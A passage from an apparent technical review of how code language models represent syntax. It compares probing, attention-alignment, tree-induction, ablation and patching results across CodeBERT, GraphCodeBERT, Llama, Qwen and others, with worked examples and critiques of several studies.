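|---|---|---|
| Highest attention alignment of any head | 67.25% | 59% |
| Distance probe, layer 5 (Spearman correlation) | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| AST-Probe, best layer (F1) | 0.7513 | 0.7545 |
| DirectProbe, tree distance, layer 5 (average accuracy) | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Tree induction with bias, layer 9 (F1) | 50.18 | 54.80 |

GraphCodeBERT is clearly ahead only in tree induction. Its lead on AST-Probe in Python and JavaScript comes entirely from precision, and CodeBERT has slightly higher recall in both (0.7657 against 0.7647 in Python). DirectProbe shows no advantage for GraphCodeBERT on tree distance. When the second token of each pair had to be an identifier, CodeBERT was ahead in layer 5, averaging 0.70 against 0.67.

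Data-flow training may have made the syntax tree easier to see in GraphCodeBERT's attention without adding much information about it. That would help tree induction, which cannot filter out irrelevant information, but would hardly affect the scores of probes, which learn their own filter. This explanation fits four of the five rows, but nobody has tested it.

The remaining row, attention alignment, compares only one head from each model. Wan and colleagues also do not say whether they gave GraphCodeBERT the data flow graph along with the code. If they did, some of its attention went to the graph's variables, which are not in the syntax tree, and Guo and colleagues found that the model pays more attention to these variables than to the code tokens. If Wan and colleagues supplied only the code, the model was missing part of its usual input.

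Guo and colleagues separated the effect of data flow on code search from that of additional training by removing all data flow from GraphCodeBERT, which lowered its score from 71.3 to 69.3 per cent. They also tested whether both versions could tell if a comment correctly described a piece of code. In their example, the version without data flow labelled mismatched comments as correct, while the full version got every case right. Data flow therefore helps with some tasks, but these results don't show that it improves how well the model captures syntax. Running the three methods on both versions would test that directly.

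### Why a tree cannot represent data flow

Tree induction cannot test whether data-flow training improves how a model represents data flow, the most natural place to look for a benefit, because every group in an induced tree is an unbroken stretch of code. In `if a == b: return a`, the shortest stretch with both occurrences of `a` is `a == b: return a`, which is six of the seven tokens, so no tree can group the two occurrences without everything in between. If the line ended in `return a - b`, the links between the two `a`s and the two `b`s would also cross, which a tree cannot represent because its groups never partly overlap.

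Even a tree that could join distant tokens could not always represent data flow, because it has only one path between any two nodes. Suppose both branches of an `if` statement assign a value to `x`, and two later lines read `x`. Each of those lines may get its value from either assignment, so there are four links among four occurrences of `x`, but a tree with four nodes has only three links.

Attention analysis can cover data flow by changing f(*i*, *j*) to equal 1 when one token's value comes from the other, instead of when they are siblings. Probing needs a bigger change because distance is the same in both directions, while data flow has a direction and many variables have no connection at all. Researchers therefore classify pairs of tokens instead of predicting distances.

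Wan and colleagues left data flow for future work, and later studies found smaller differences between the models than one might expect. These are the results of the data-flow test that Anand and colleagues ran with DirectProbe:

| Average accuracy on data flow | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

CodeBERT does almost as well as GraphCodeBERT, although it was not trained on data flow. GraphCodeBERT's advantage is greatest in the last layer, so its training may have done more to preserve data-flow information than to create it.

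Ma and colleagues found a benefit on a harder task, in which a probe must predict whether two pieces of code belong to the same network of dependences, even if they are far apart. GraphCodeBERT did best of the four smaller models on Java programs. CodeT5 matched it for data dependence on C and C++ programs.

They also counted the attention heads that give more attention to related code than to unrelated code:

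| Relation | CodeBERT, Java | GraphCodeBERT, Java | CodeBERT, C/C++ | GraphCodeBERT, C/C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data dependence | 133 | 135 | 115 | 124 |
| Control dependence | 65 | 71 | 93 | 86 |
| Control flow | 129 | 136 | 141 | 139 |

Nearly all of each model's 144 heads qualify for control flow, but it is unlikely that so many specialise in the order of execution. A line usually runs just after the line above it, so a head that attends to nearby code would qualify too. The test also used more than 10,000 inputs, enough for a tiny difference to be statistically significant.

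In CodeBERT, 99 per cent of the data-dependence heads in C and C++ also qualified in Java, but a random selection of heads would overlap almost as much, because 92 per cent of all heads qualified in Java. This weakens Ma and colleagues' inference from the overlap between languages that models share attention patterns across them. As with siblings, the counts should be compared with a baseline that depends only on position.

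### Reading the results together

Using several methods on the same model helps most when their results differ. If a probe recovers the tree but induction from the same vectors fails, the vectors may encode the tree mixed with other information, or the probe may have learned to parse from its training programs. Testing the probe on a model with random layers helps distinguish these explanations. AST-Probe's score falls by half on a CodeBERT with random layers, so mixing is probably the main reason induction from the vectors produced poor trees.

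A structural probe should rarely do worse than untrained induction from the same vectors, because the probe's trained linear map can leave the vectors as they are. If it did do worse, the most likely causes would be too little training data for the probe or a lucky choice of setting for the induction. It would be more interesting if induction from attention succeeded where the probe failed, because attention rows can reflect relations that no linear map of the vectors shows.

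If some heads align closely with the tree but a probe finds no tree structure, the heads might link siblings while moving almost no information between them. Saad and Sharma's contribution lengths would show this. The heads might also move something unrelated to the tree, such as a variable's name. If the probe succeeds but no head aligns, the information may have travelled through intermediate tokens or in small amounts through many heads. The probe may also be relying on word order, which a control with shuffled tree distances would show.

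A model could fail all three tests and still have learned the grammar. It might represent the grammar non-linearly, or divide programs into different groups than the parser does. Researchers would then have to look at its behaviour, for example whether the code it writes is valid.

Positive results from all three methods can reflect the same limited ability, so together they are weaker evidence that a model has learned syntax than three independent results would be. For example, a model that only matches brackets and tracks position would have bracket-matching heads that align well with the syntax tree. A probe would roughly recover tree distance from its vectors, and its attention might change sharply at brackets, where induction should often split the code.

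Scoring each node type separately would expose such a model and help explain CodeBERT's mixed results. Without the bias, induction from CodeBERT recovered most arguments but missed most parameter lists. If a probe found both equally well, the induction method would be the reason the lists were missed. If the probe missed the same lists, CodeBERT probably represents them poorly. Hernández López and colleagues could check this using the trees they have already rebuilt.

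## Larger models that read left to right

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT have 12 layers and hidden vectors of 768 numbers. Current code generators are far larger. The 2025 survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* lists StarCoder with 40 layers and vectors of 6,144 numbers, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with 64 layers and vectors of 5,120. Both models read left to right. Research on natural language has also concentrated on encoders. Of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 59 per cent tested only encoders and 13 per cent compared encoders with left-to-right models.

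The distance probe's square matrix has 589,824 entries for CodeBERT but about 26 million for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so the probe for the larger model could learn much more grammar from its own training programs. A baseline with random layers therefore matters even more for large models.

### Attention that only runs backwards

In `if a == b: return a`, there are 42 ordered pairs of different tokens, and the mask in a left-to-right model removes half of them. Each of the five sibling pairs still has one direction left, so a head can reach full precision. If scoring counts each direction as a separate link, the tree has ten links and the head can find at most five, so its recall cannot exceed 50%. To compare left-to-right and bidirectional models fairly, researchers should count each pair once.

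A fixed cut-off is also easier to exceed at early positions, where attention is divided among fewer tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so that weight is always 1. The second token has at least one weight of 0.5 or more, and the third has at least one of 1/3 or more. Every head therefore has a weight above 0.3 in each of its first three rows, whatever it has learned. With a cut-off of 0.05, a head that spreads its attention evenly has every weight above the cut-off in each of the first 19 rows.

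Later rows can have the opposite problem. Hayes and colleagues found that many heads in GPT-2 attend mostly to the first token. If that token gets 0.90 of a row's weight, the others share 0.10, and at most one of them can exceed even the lower cut-off. Researchers can leave out the first token and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. This works well when the model puts a special start token before the code. Otherwise the first token is part of the code, such as `if` or `def`, and leaving it out also removes its links to its siblings.

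Tree induction has a further difficulty because it compares the attention rows of neighbouring tokens, and in a left-to-right model each row covers one more token than the row before. Take a head that spreads its attention evenly over everything it can see. Its first rows are (1), (1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If missing entries count as zero, the Hellinger distances for the running example are:

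| Gap | `if` – `a` | `a` – `==` | `==` – `b` | `b` – `:` | `:` – `return` | `return` – `a` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The distances fall from left to right, so the rule splits off the first remaining token every time and produces a right-branching tree. The head has learned nothing about the code, and the lean to the right comes entirely from the mask. The English results of Kim and colleagues may show the same effect. Adding a right-branching bias raised BERT-base's F1 by 9.9 points but GPT-2's by only 4.2, as one would expect if GPT-2's scores already leaned to the right. (This explanation applies only if GPT-2's best setting used attention.)

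To correct for this, a researcher can drop the last entry of the longer row and rescale the rest to sum to 1 before comparing two rows. The head that spreads its attention evenly then gets a distance of 0 at every gap. Testing a left-to-right model with random weights would show whether any bias remains.

### Structure that later tokens decide

Hidden vectors have a limit that no correction to the scores can remove. Compare the trees of `return a` and `return a + b`:

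```
return_statement          return_statement
├── return                ├── return
└── a                     └── binary_operator
                              ├── a
                              ├── +
                              └── b
```

The tree distance between `return` and `a` is 2 in the first program and 3 in the second. If the code before them is the same, a left-to-right model computes identical vectors for `return` and `a` in both programs, because neither token can attend to the `+`. Any probe that reads only those two vectors must therefore predict the same distance for both programs.

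If the line ends after the name in 60 per cent of such cases, no probe of the left-to-right model can give the exact distance more than 60 per cent of the time, and its average error will be at least 0.4 edges. An encoder does not have this limit. The left-to-right model's vector for `a` may well contain a good guess about whether an operator will follow, since the model's task is to predict the next token, but a probe cannot use that guess to determine which of the two trees is correct.

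Many pairs have this problem. In the running example, a pair's distance is settled only if no valid continuation could change it after the model has read the pair's later token:

| Later token | Pairs it completes | Already settled |
|---|---|---|
| first `a` | 1 | 0 |
| `==` | 2 | 1 |
| `b` | 3 | 0 |
| `:` | 4 | 4 |
| `return` | 5 | 5 |
| final `a` | 6 | 0 |

Only 10 of the 21 distances are settled. When the model reads `b`, the line could still continue with `+ c`, which would put `b` one level deeper. The colon ends the condition and settles every distance between the colon and the condition's tokens. Pairs that end in a name are especially likely to remain unsettled.

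Labels can also depend on later tokens. `[a, b]` is a list and `[a for a in b]` is a list comprehension, but the two are identical up to `a`. AST-Probe predicts the label of the whole group from the gap between `[` and `a`. In a left-to-right model, the representations of those two tokens don't depend on anything after `a`, so the probe can't reliably tell which label is correct.

The limit on unlabelled trees is looser because the cutting rule uses only the order of the gap scores, and later tokens can still change a score's rank. Suppose the two gaps in `a + b` have scores of 0.5 and 0.3. If `* c` follows and the gap before `*` scores 0.2, the rule cuts first after `a` and keeps `b * c` together. If `+ c` follows and the gap before the second `+` scores 0.8, the rule cuts there first and keeps `a + b` together. Both trees are correct, and the first two scores are the same in each case.

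However, a model's vectors would have to be arranged in exactly this way, whereas the induction rule assumes that neighbouring tokens differ more where larger groups meet. When the model reads the `a` in `return a`, the size of the group still depends on tokens it has not read. The gap between `return` and `a` has a split height of 1 if the line ends there and 3 if `+ b` follows.

*CoHalLo* (2025), a method for locating errors in generated code, also converts the syntax tree to a binary tree, but records how far below the root each pair of neighbouring tokens joins. Counting from the root reduces the target's dependence on later tokens but does not eliminate it. The gap between `return` and `a` has depth 0 in both programs, but adding `+ c` to `a + b` moves the first gap from depth 0 to depth 1.

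### Following the parse as it develops

One fair way to test a left-to-right model is to score it only on the settled pairs, which a parser can identify automatically, and to score an encoder on the same pairs for comparison. But this leaves out most relations between keywords and names, which are among the most interesting. The alternative is to let the probe use later tokens when predicting how earlier ones are related.

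In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) tried both the ordinary distance probe and a probe of this second kind on GPT-2. With the distance probe, the largest GPT-2 reached a Spearman correlation of 0.85 on English, the same as BERT-base, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. So the limit on single pairs does not prevent a high correlation over whole sentences.

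Part of the explanation is that later vectors can change the tree. In "Even though the band left the party went on", a reader at first takes "the party" to be what the band left, and the probe's tree likewise links "left" and "party". When "went" is added, its vector lies closer to "party" than the vector for "left" does, and the minimum spanning tree drops the link between "left" and "party". The tree changes even though the predicted distance between those two words stays the same, just as the second `+` changed the tree of `a + b`.

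Eisape and colleagues' own probes copy the steps of a parser that keeps unfinished pieces on a stack. At each step, the probe chooses between joining the top two pieces, in either direction, and moving on to the next word. The version that parsed best computes

P(action) ∝ exp(e · MLP([h₁, h₂]) + b)

where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden vectors of the main words of the top two pieces, MLP is a small trained network, and *e* and *b* are learned values for each action. The method keeps up to ten candidate parses and drops the less likely ones as it reads on. This version did better than one based on distances and depths, so Eisape and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's representation of syntax may resemble a stack without following the geometry of the distance probe. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applied the same kind of probe to Pythia-70m,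 a much smaller model.

Code would suit this method well. Parsers for programming languages commonly look at the next token before they act, and a probe could do the same. After `return a`, a line break means the two tokens form a complete statement, while a `+` means `a` must first join an expression. The parser supplies the correct action at every step. As with any trained probe, the score would need to be compared with a baseline from random layers.

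### Long distances and deep nesting

Some weaknesses of structural probes occur in both left-to-right models and encoders. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) trained probes on English text, using vectors from two left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, and from the encoder BERT-large. They then tested the probes separately on distant words, deep nesting and unpredictable words.

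Separating a subject from its verb by three words, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered the share of correctly recovered links by about 0.4 compared with sentences where the two are adjacent. Nesting also lowered accuracy, and at a depth of 10 the trained probe did about as well as raw distances between the model's vectors. The predictability of the words had little effect.

This is a concern for code, where an `else` can be fifty lines from its `if` and a `return` can be nested in a loop within a condition within a method. Wan and colleagues scored their distance probe on programs of at most 50 tokens, so their correlation of 0.85 is little evidence of how it handles such cases. Still, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the probes recovered links in ordinary sentences far more accurately than raw distances did.

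### Size and fine-tuning

Anand and colleagues tested code models with up to 3.7 billion parameters. They report that the larger models, and models fine-tuned for a particular task, encode fewer relations between tokens than small pretrained ones. The largest, CodeGen, reads left to right. In its deeper layers, even the best attention heads linked hardly any related tokens.

The mask and the first token could account for much of that attention result. Anand and colleagues compared the models at a single attention cut-off of 0.05. A head that gives most of its attention to the first token can rarely pass that cut-off on other tokens. The paper's results for hidden vectors do not depend on attention weights. The table shows DirectProbe's accuracy on tree distance in the last layer, averaged over the five distances. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20.

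| Model | Parameters | Keyword and any token | Keyword and name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| CodeT5+ | 220 million | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| CodeT5+, version for summaries and search | 220 million | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| CodeT5+ | 770 million | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| CodeT5+ | 2 billion | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| CodeGen | 3.7 billion | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Anand and colleagues attribute the pattern to memorisation and shortcuts. Code is repetitive, larger models memorise more of their training data, and benchmarks may contain programs the models have already seen. Large models could therefore do well on benchmarks without encoding much syntax. Models fine-tuned to summarise code may also rely on function names instead of the code's logic. Each of these points comes from earlier studies, and Anand and colleagues did not test whether their own models had memorised anything.

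The table gives this explanation little support. The cleanest test of size is between the 220- and 770-million-parameter versions of CodeT5+, which share a design, and their scores are almost equal. The lowest scores belong to a small model that was trained differently. The drop at 2 billion parameters coincides with a change of design. That version's encoder is based on a 350-million-parameter model, and the row presumably describes the encoder, since the decoder has separate results. If so, the row does not measure the effect of having 2 billion parameters.

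The limit on left-to-right vectors does not fully explain CodeGen's scores either. Anand and colleagues give `if var1:` versus `if var1 == var2:` as an example of a distinction that models should encode, but no left-to-right model can make it when it reads `var1`. They also expect vectors to differ between ordinary parameters and those with default values, but in `def f(a=1)` only the `=` after `a` reveals the difference. CodeGen's training includes filling in the middle of a program after reading the end, but this does not remove the problem, because when the model reads a program in its normal order, each token's vector still depends only on that token and those before it.

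If this limit were the main cause, CodeGen should do worst on pairs with names, whose distances so often remain open. It actually does slightly better on them than on other pairs, and matches GraphCodeBERT. CodeGen also equals or nearly equals GraphCodeBERT at telling siblings from non-siblings. The limit must exist, but these results do not show how much it costs. (It would cost less if many of the names came before their keywords.)

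The choice of layer also affects the results. A left-to-right model predicts the next token from its last layer, so that layer may contain less information about the current token. CodeGen's average for keywords paired with any token was 0.64 in layer 8, against 0.57 in the last layer. Even the layer 8 average is below CodeBERT's 0.76 in layer 5. DirectProbe also cannot exclude irrelevant parts of a vector, which could put models with longer vectors at a disadvantage.

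Even a reliable drop in probe scores would not show that large models handle syntax less well. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, examined 32 open-weight models and found that the syntactic features recovered by probes did not predict how well the models did on tests of English syntax. Researchers could test the memorisation explanation directly by comparing a model's performance on newly written programs and familiar ones. They could test the other explanation by scoring CodeGen on settled pairs alone to see whether the gap to the encoders closes.

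### Node types in Llama and Qwen

The most detailed recent study of larger models is *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, by Zhe Yin, Xiaodong Gu and Beijun Shen, which appeared at the software engineering conference FSE in 2026. They examined two models that read left to right: Llama-3.1-8B, trained on general text and code, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a specialised code model. They used C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript programs from HumanEval-X, a collection of programming problems with solutions in several languages.

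For each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict the type of a token's syntax tree node, such as a function definition or a loop, from the token's hidden vector. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum near layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and then rose again. In the encoder studies, by contrast, structural probes recovered trees best from the middle layers.

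The two probes test different things, so their results need not conflict. A node type is a property of one token. `return` nearly always belongs to a return statement and `==` to a comparison, so a classifier can get many answers right just by recognising the token, which is easiest in the early layers. Tree distance is a relation between two tokens, so a distance probe needs context, which the model builds up over successive layers.

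Yin and colleagues' second experiment fits this explanation. They averaged a program's hidden vectors and measured how similar the result was to the average for the same program with randomly renamed variables. They also compared solutions to the same problem in two languages. Similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and 31 to 43 of Qwen, which they call "concept layers". Vectors that change little when names change presumably carry less information about which token they belong to, so a classifier that relies on recognising tokens would be less accurate.

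High similarity between equivalent programs is informative only if unrelated programs are less similar. Yin and colleagues tested this on code clones, which are programs that do the same thing in different ways. Using only the similarity of the averaged vectors, they identified clones with an F1 of 0.823 at layer 9 of Llama, compared with 0.684 when they asked the model directly. For Qwen, the best layer reached about 0.86, compared with 0.768 with direct prompting.

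The layers called "middle" here also range widely, from 28 per cent of the way through Llama (layer 9 of 32) to 56 per cent of the way through Qwen (layer 36 of 64). In CodeBERT, tree distance was clearest at layer 5, 42 per cent of the way through. For English, Diego-Simón and colleagues used vectors from layer 16 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, because earlier work had found dependency trees clearest there. Reading left to right therefore doesn't seem to prevent the middle layers from representing tree structure well.

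Nobody has trained a distance probe and a node-type classifier on the same layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison would need a baseline that predicts the node type from the token alone, which Yin and colleagues do not report. If the middle layers were weak only at recognising tokens, their raw accuracy would drop without reducing their lead over this baseline.

### Neurons for particular programming languages

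Yin and colleagues also looked for neurons that matter mainly for one programming language. A neuron here is a single number, its activation, that a layer computes on the way to its output. Each neuron gets a score for each language:

score = average of |activation| × |gradient of the loss|

The gradient measures how strongly the model's prediction error responds to a small change in the activation. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.05. A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other and is among the top 1 per cent.

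They then set these neurons to zero and had the model write programs. A problem counts as solved if at least one of three attempts passes its tests. As a control, they set the same number of random neurons to zero:

| Neurons set to zero | Number | Problems solved before | After | After, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, C++ | 2,290 | 47.6% | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Llama, Python | 4,656 | 46.3% | 7.9% | 37.8% |
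| Llama, Go | 315 | 34.8% | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| Qwen, C++ | 1,931 | 79.3% | 40.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen, Python | 9,400 | 76.8% | 43.9% | 54.9% |
| Qwen, Go | 6,110 | 71.3% | 4.3% | 58.0% |

Without 315 of its neurons, about 0.02 per cent of the total, Llama solves almost no problems in Go but still solves 44.5 per cent in Python. An older method, which selects neurons by how often they are active and ignores the gradient, found 1,260 neurons for Go, but removing them barely affected the model's performance in Go.

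The separation between languages is sometimes less clear. Removing Llama's Python neurons also cut its JavaScript score from 40.9 to 9.2 per cent, though the corresponding change in Qwen was tiny. In Qwen, removing random neurons produced much of the same loss in Python. Yin and colleagues found a further set, less than 1 per cent of all neurons, that matters for every language. Without these neurons, neither model solved any problems.

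The experiment shows that the models need these neurons to write working programs in a given language, which no probe could show. It doesn't show that the neurons represent syntax, because a program can fail its tests due to a wrong library function or faulty logic as well as a missing bracket. Counting how many failed programs still parsed would help separate these causes.

Yin and colleagues also used their findings to improve training. They fine-tuned only the parts of Llama that contain Python neurons, which raised its Python score on another benchmark from 36 to 46 per cent. LoRA, a standard method that trains small added matrices, raised it to 42. All the scores are multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests that there were 50 problems and that the two methods' Python scores differ by only two of them. LoRA did better on JavaScript, with 52 per cent against 44. Averaged over the five languages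 they trained on, their method lowered scores in the other languages by 2.6 per cent, against 7.0 for LoRA. They also trained Llama's concept layers and the layers above them to summarise Python and Java, then Ruby. The resulting Ruby summaries scored slightly higher than those produced by applying LoRA to a broad set of layers.

### Access to a model's internals

All three methods need a model's attention weights or hidden vectors. Researchers can get these by running an open-weight model themselves. Companies that offer closed models return generated text and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention weights or hidden vectors. *Derivational Probing* accordingly describes its method as applicable to "any open neural model".

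Yin and colleagues say their results may not extend to closed models, models with more than 70 billion parameters, or models that use only some of their parts for each token. Outsiders could study the last two kinds where the weights are open. Only a closed model's developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can run any of the three methods on it. Everyone else has to work from its output, for example by checking whether the code it writes parses or whether its answers change when someone renames the variables.

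## Testing whether the model uses the structure

Attention analysis, structural probing and tree induction can show that a model contains information about the syntax tree, but not that the information affects the model's output. Suppose a layer gives each token a vector of two numbers, one for its name and one for its depth in the tree. If every later layer multiplies the second number by zero, a probe on the first layer's vectors can still read the depth, but changing that number would not affect the output. To find out whether a model uses some structure, researchers have to alter the model's representation of it and check whether the output changes.

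In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found that the English encoder BERT-base holds information about where phrases begin that it does not seem to need for predicting words. A linear classifier using a word's last hidden vector correctly identified whether the word began a phrase 85 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for always giving the more common answer. After they erased this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting the word was 94.2 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent before.

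Because BERT's input included the word it had to predict, the model hardly needed information about phrases. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word and erased the phrase information from the middle layers, accuracy fell slightly. The phrase information in the last layer may have been left over after earlier layers had used it. A finding that a model doesn't use some information therefore applies only to the layer and task tested.

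### Attention as an explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show why a model made its prediction. They used recurrent models rather than Transformers. In these models, a recurrent network read a text in both directions and gave each word a hidden vector. A single attention layer then combined these vectors into one, which the model used to make its prediction.

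"Attention is not Explanation" first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the prediction changed when the word was removed, and how sensitive the prediction was to small changes in the word's input. For film reviews, the rank correlations with attention were only about 0.30 and 0.37. The paper then shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and kept everything else the same. In many texts the prediction barely changed, even when one word had received most of the attention.

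In their last experiment, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model attended mainly to "waste". They found weights that favoured "was" and gave the same prediction. This can happen because each hidden vector also reflects the surrounding words. If the vectors for "waste" and "was" both encode that the review is negative, it matters little which of them gets the weight. In a simpler model, whose word vectors did not depend on their neighbours, the correlation with sensitivity rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

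Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search was too unconstrained because it chose new attention weights separately for each text, and that nobody had shown a trained model would produce such weights. They therefore trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the weights could not differ from the original's as much as in the earlier search.

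They also tested whether the weights were useful outside the model that produced them. They gave the weights to a simple model that looks at each word in isolation. These are the F1 scores:

| Model and weights | Diabetes records | Anaemia records | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
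| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, original's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, imitator's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simple model on every task, while the imitator's weights made it much worse on both kinds of review, so the learned weights pick out informative words. This result needs some caution, because the original model did almost as well with equal weights on review sentences (second row). The difference was even smaller on two news tasks, which Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped because attention can't explain much in a model that works about as well without it.

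The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that different attention weights can produce the same predictions, and they warn against treating attention as the only faithful account of a decision. They defend it as one plausible account among several that may be possible.

Neither paper casts doubt on the alignment results for code, in which Wan and colleagues measured which tokens a head links. But a head may link siblings without the model relying on it to write correct code, so that reliance needs separate evidence. The 2019 experiments cannot settle the question for CodeBERT, because changing a weight in layer 3 affects everything computed after it. The equal-weights test would be easy to apply to CodeBERT, though Wan and colleagues did not run it. A researcher could make the model's best-aligned head, in layer 11, attend equally to all tokens, then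 check whether the model gets worse at predicting hidden colons and brackets.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends against using attention to find which input words mattered. Other methods are designed to measure that, such as removing words and observing the output. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, compared 12 ways of scoring words in descriptions of programming tasks, across six models. Methods that altered the description agreed best with the words programmers had marked as important, but this agreement doesn't show that the model uses those words. Altering the input does show which words a model depends on, but not whether the model has arranged them in a tree.

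### Removing a head or a layer

Ablation tests whether a model depends on one of its parts. For example, a model might predict the hidden `:` in `if a == b: return a` with a probability of 0.90. The researcher runs the model again, replacing the output of one attention head and letting the later layers compute as usual. If the probability drops to 0.40, the head's effect is 0.50. Repeating the test with hidden names shows whether the head matters specifically for grammar or for predictions in general.

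The head's output can be replaced with zero or with its average over many programs. Later layers may never have received a zero in training, so zeros can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the missing information. An average is closer to what those layers usually receive, but contains nothing specific to the program being tested. Even with an average, a null result is hard to interpret, because if two heads both pass on the fact that an `if` is open, removing only one may change nothing.

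Researchers have applied ablation to what models know about security. Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, asked Gemma-2-2b, a general language model with 26 layers, to classify C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe. They then removed parts of the model and tested it on functions it had originally classified correctly:

| Part removed | Vulnerable functions still recognised | Safe functions still recognised |
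|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Al Atiiq and colleagues conclude that the model relies on "safety detectors", heads that recognise safe patterns such as boundary checks, and classifies code as vulnerable when these heads are inactive. Their evidence is that the five most distinctive heads focused more sharply on safe code. But if they were right, removing a safety detector should make the model classify more code as vulnerable. The ablation table includes only one of the five, head 2 in layer 0, and removing it made the model classify less code as vulnerable.

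A bias towards answering "safe" may explain the whole table. The accompanying overall accuracies imply that only about 27 per cent of the tested functions were vulnerable, although the original collection was half vulnerable and half safe. If the test included every function the model had classified correctly, the model had missed most of the vulnerable ones, so it already tended to answer "safe". Damaging the model may just make it give that answer more often. The table also has no row for removing 20 random neurons, which would show how much damage any removal of that size does.

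### Patching in values from another program

Patching replaces the output of one part of a model with the output that part had on a different input. Because the replacement comes from a real run, patching can test whether the part is enough to produce a behaviour, as well as whether the model needs that part. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how researchers used patching to find where GPT models recall facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

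A researcher could test whether a model uses syntax by comparing `if a == b` with `return a == b`. The tokens match position by position, but a colon can follow only the first. Suppose a left-to-right model gives the colon a probability of 0.90 after the first and 0.05 after the second. The researcher saves one head's output at `b` in the `if` run, inserts it at `b` in the `return` run and lets the model finish. If the colon's probability rises to 0.56, the inserted output has recovered 0.51 of the 0.85 difference, or 60 per cent. The head's output must then contain information about the open `if` that the later layers use.

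Patching and ablation can single out different layers, since a layer can be necessary for a decision without being the best place to reverse it. In Gemma-2-2b, removing layer 11 did the most harm of the four layers tested. When Al Atiiq and colleagues instead inserted the average values of safe functions into vulnerable ones, the verdict changed most often at layer 14, in over 45 per cent of cases.

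### Which parts make code models prefer Python

*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, an October 2026 preprint by Kumar, Maity and colleagues, combines both methods on models that generate code. It covers ten open models with 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, five of them base models and five versions tuned to follow instructions. Despite its title, it looks for the parts of a model that make it write Python instead of Rust, C# or PHP, and does not study tree structure.

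The main prompts give one short function and end with a comment that names a language, such as `# language: python`. The next token then has to open a function, usually with `def` in Python or `fn` in Rust. The score is

preference = probability of tokens typical of the other language − probability of tokens typical of Python

If a model gives Rust's tokens a total of 0.80 and Python's 0.05, the score is 0.75. The gap between the scores after a Rust comment and after a Python comment averaged about 1.6 out of a possible 2.

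Kumar and colleagues treat each attention head and each MLP block (the small network that processes every token separately after attention) as one component. They replaced each component's output with its average and kept the 12 components whose replacement lowered the score most. They then patched the outputs of these components from a prompt in one language into the matching prompt in another, such as from Rust into Python, adding the most effective components first until they reached 90 per cent of the full set's effect. The resulting set is called a circuit. To count as specific, a circuit had to move the score towards the other language significantly more than 30 random sets of the same size did, after correction for the number of tests.

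Kumar and colleagues tested five base models on three languages. When they kept 12 components in the first step, they found a specific circuit in only 1 of the 15 combinations. When they kept 40, they found one in 6 of the 15. They ran the instruction-tuned models only with 12 components and found 2 specific circuits.

A circuit can be specific and still have little effect. Four of the six circuits closed less than 5 per cent of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. The circuit for C# in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B closed about 40 per cent, but it contained 39 of the 40 candidates, so the search had excluded only one. The most convincing result is for PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where four components closed about 70 per cent of the gap. Four is well within the limit of 12, so presumably at least one of them was missing from the first list. A component can be enough to change the model's choice even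 if removing it does not have one of the largest effects.

Attention heads were rarely selected, and most circuits consisted of MLP blocks. This suggests that attention analysis may miss the parts that matter most for some behaviours. However, the comparison is somewhat biased against heads, because each layer has many heads but only one MLP block, so a block is a much larger part of the model than a head.

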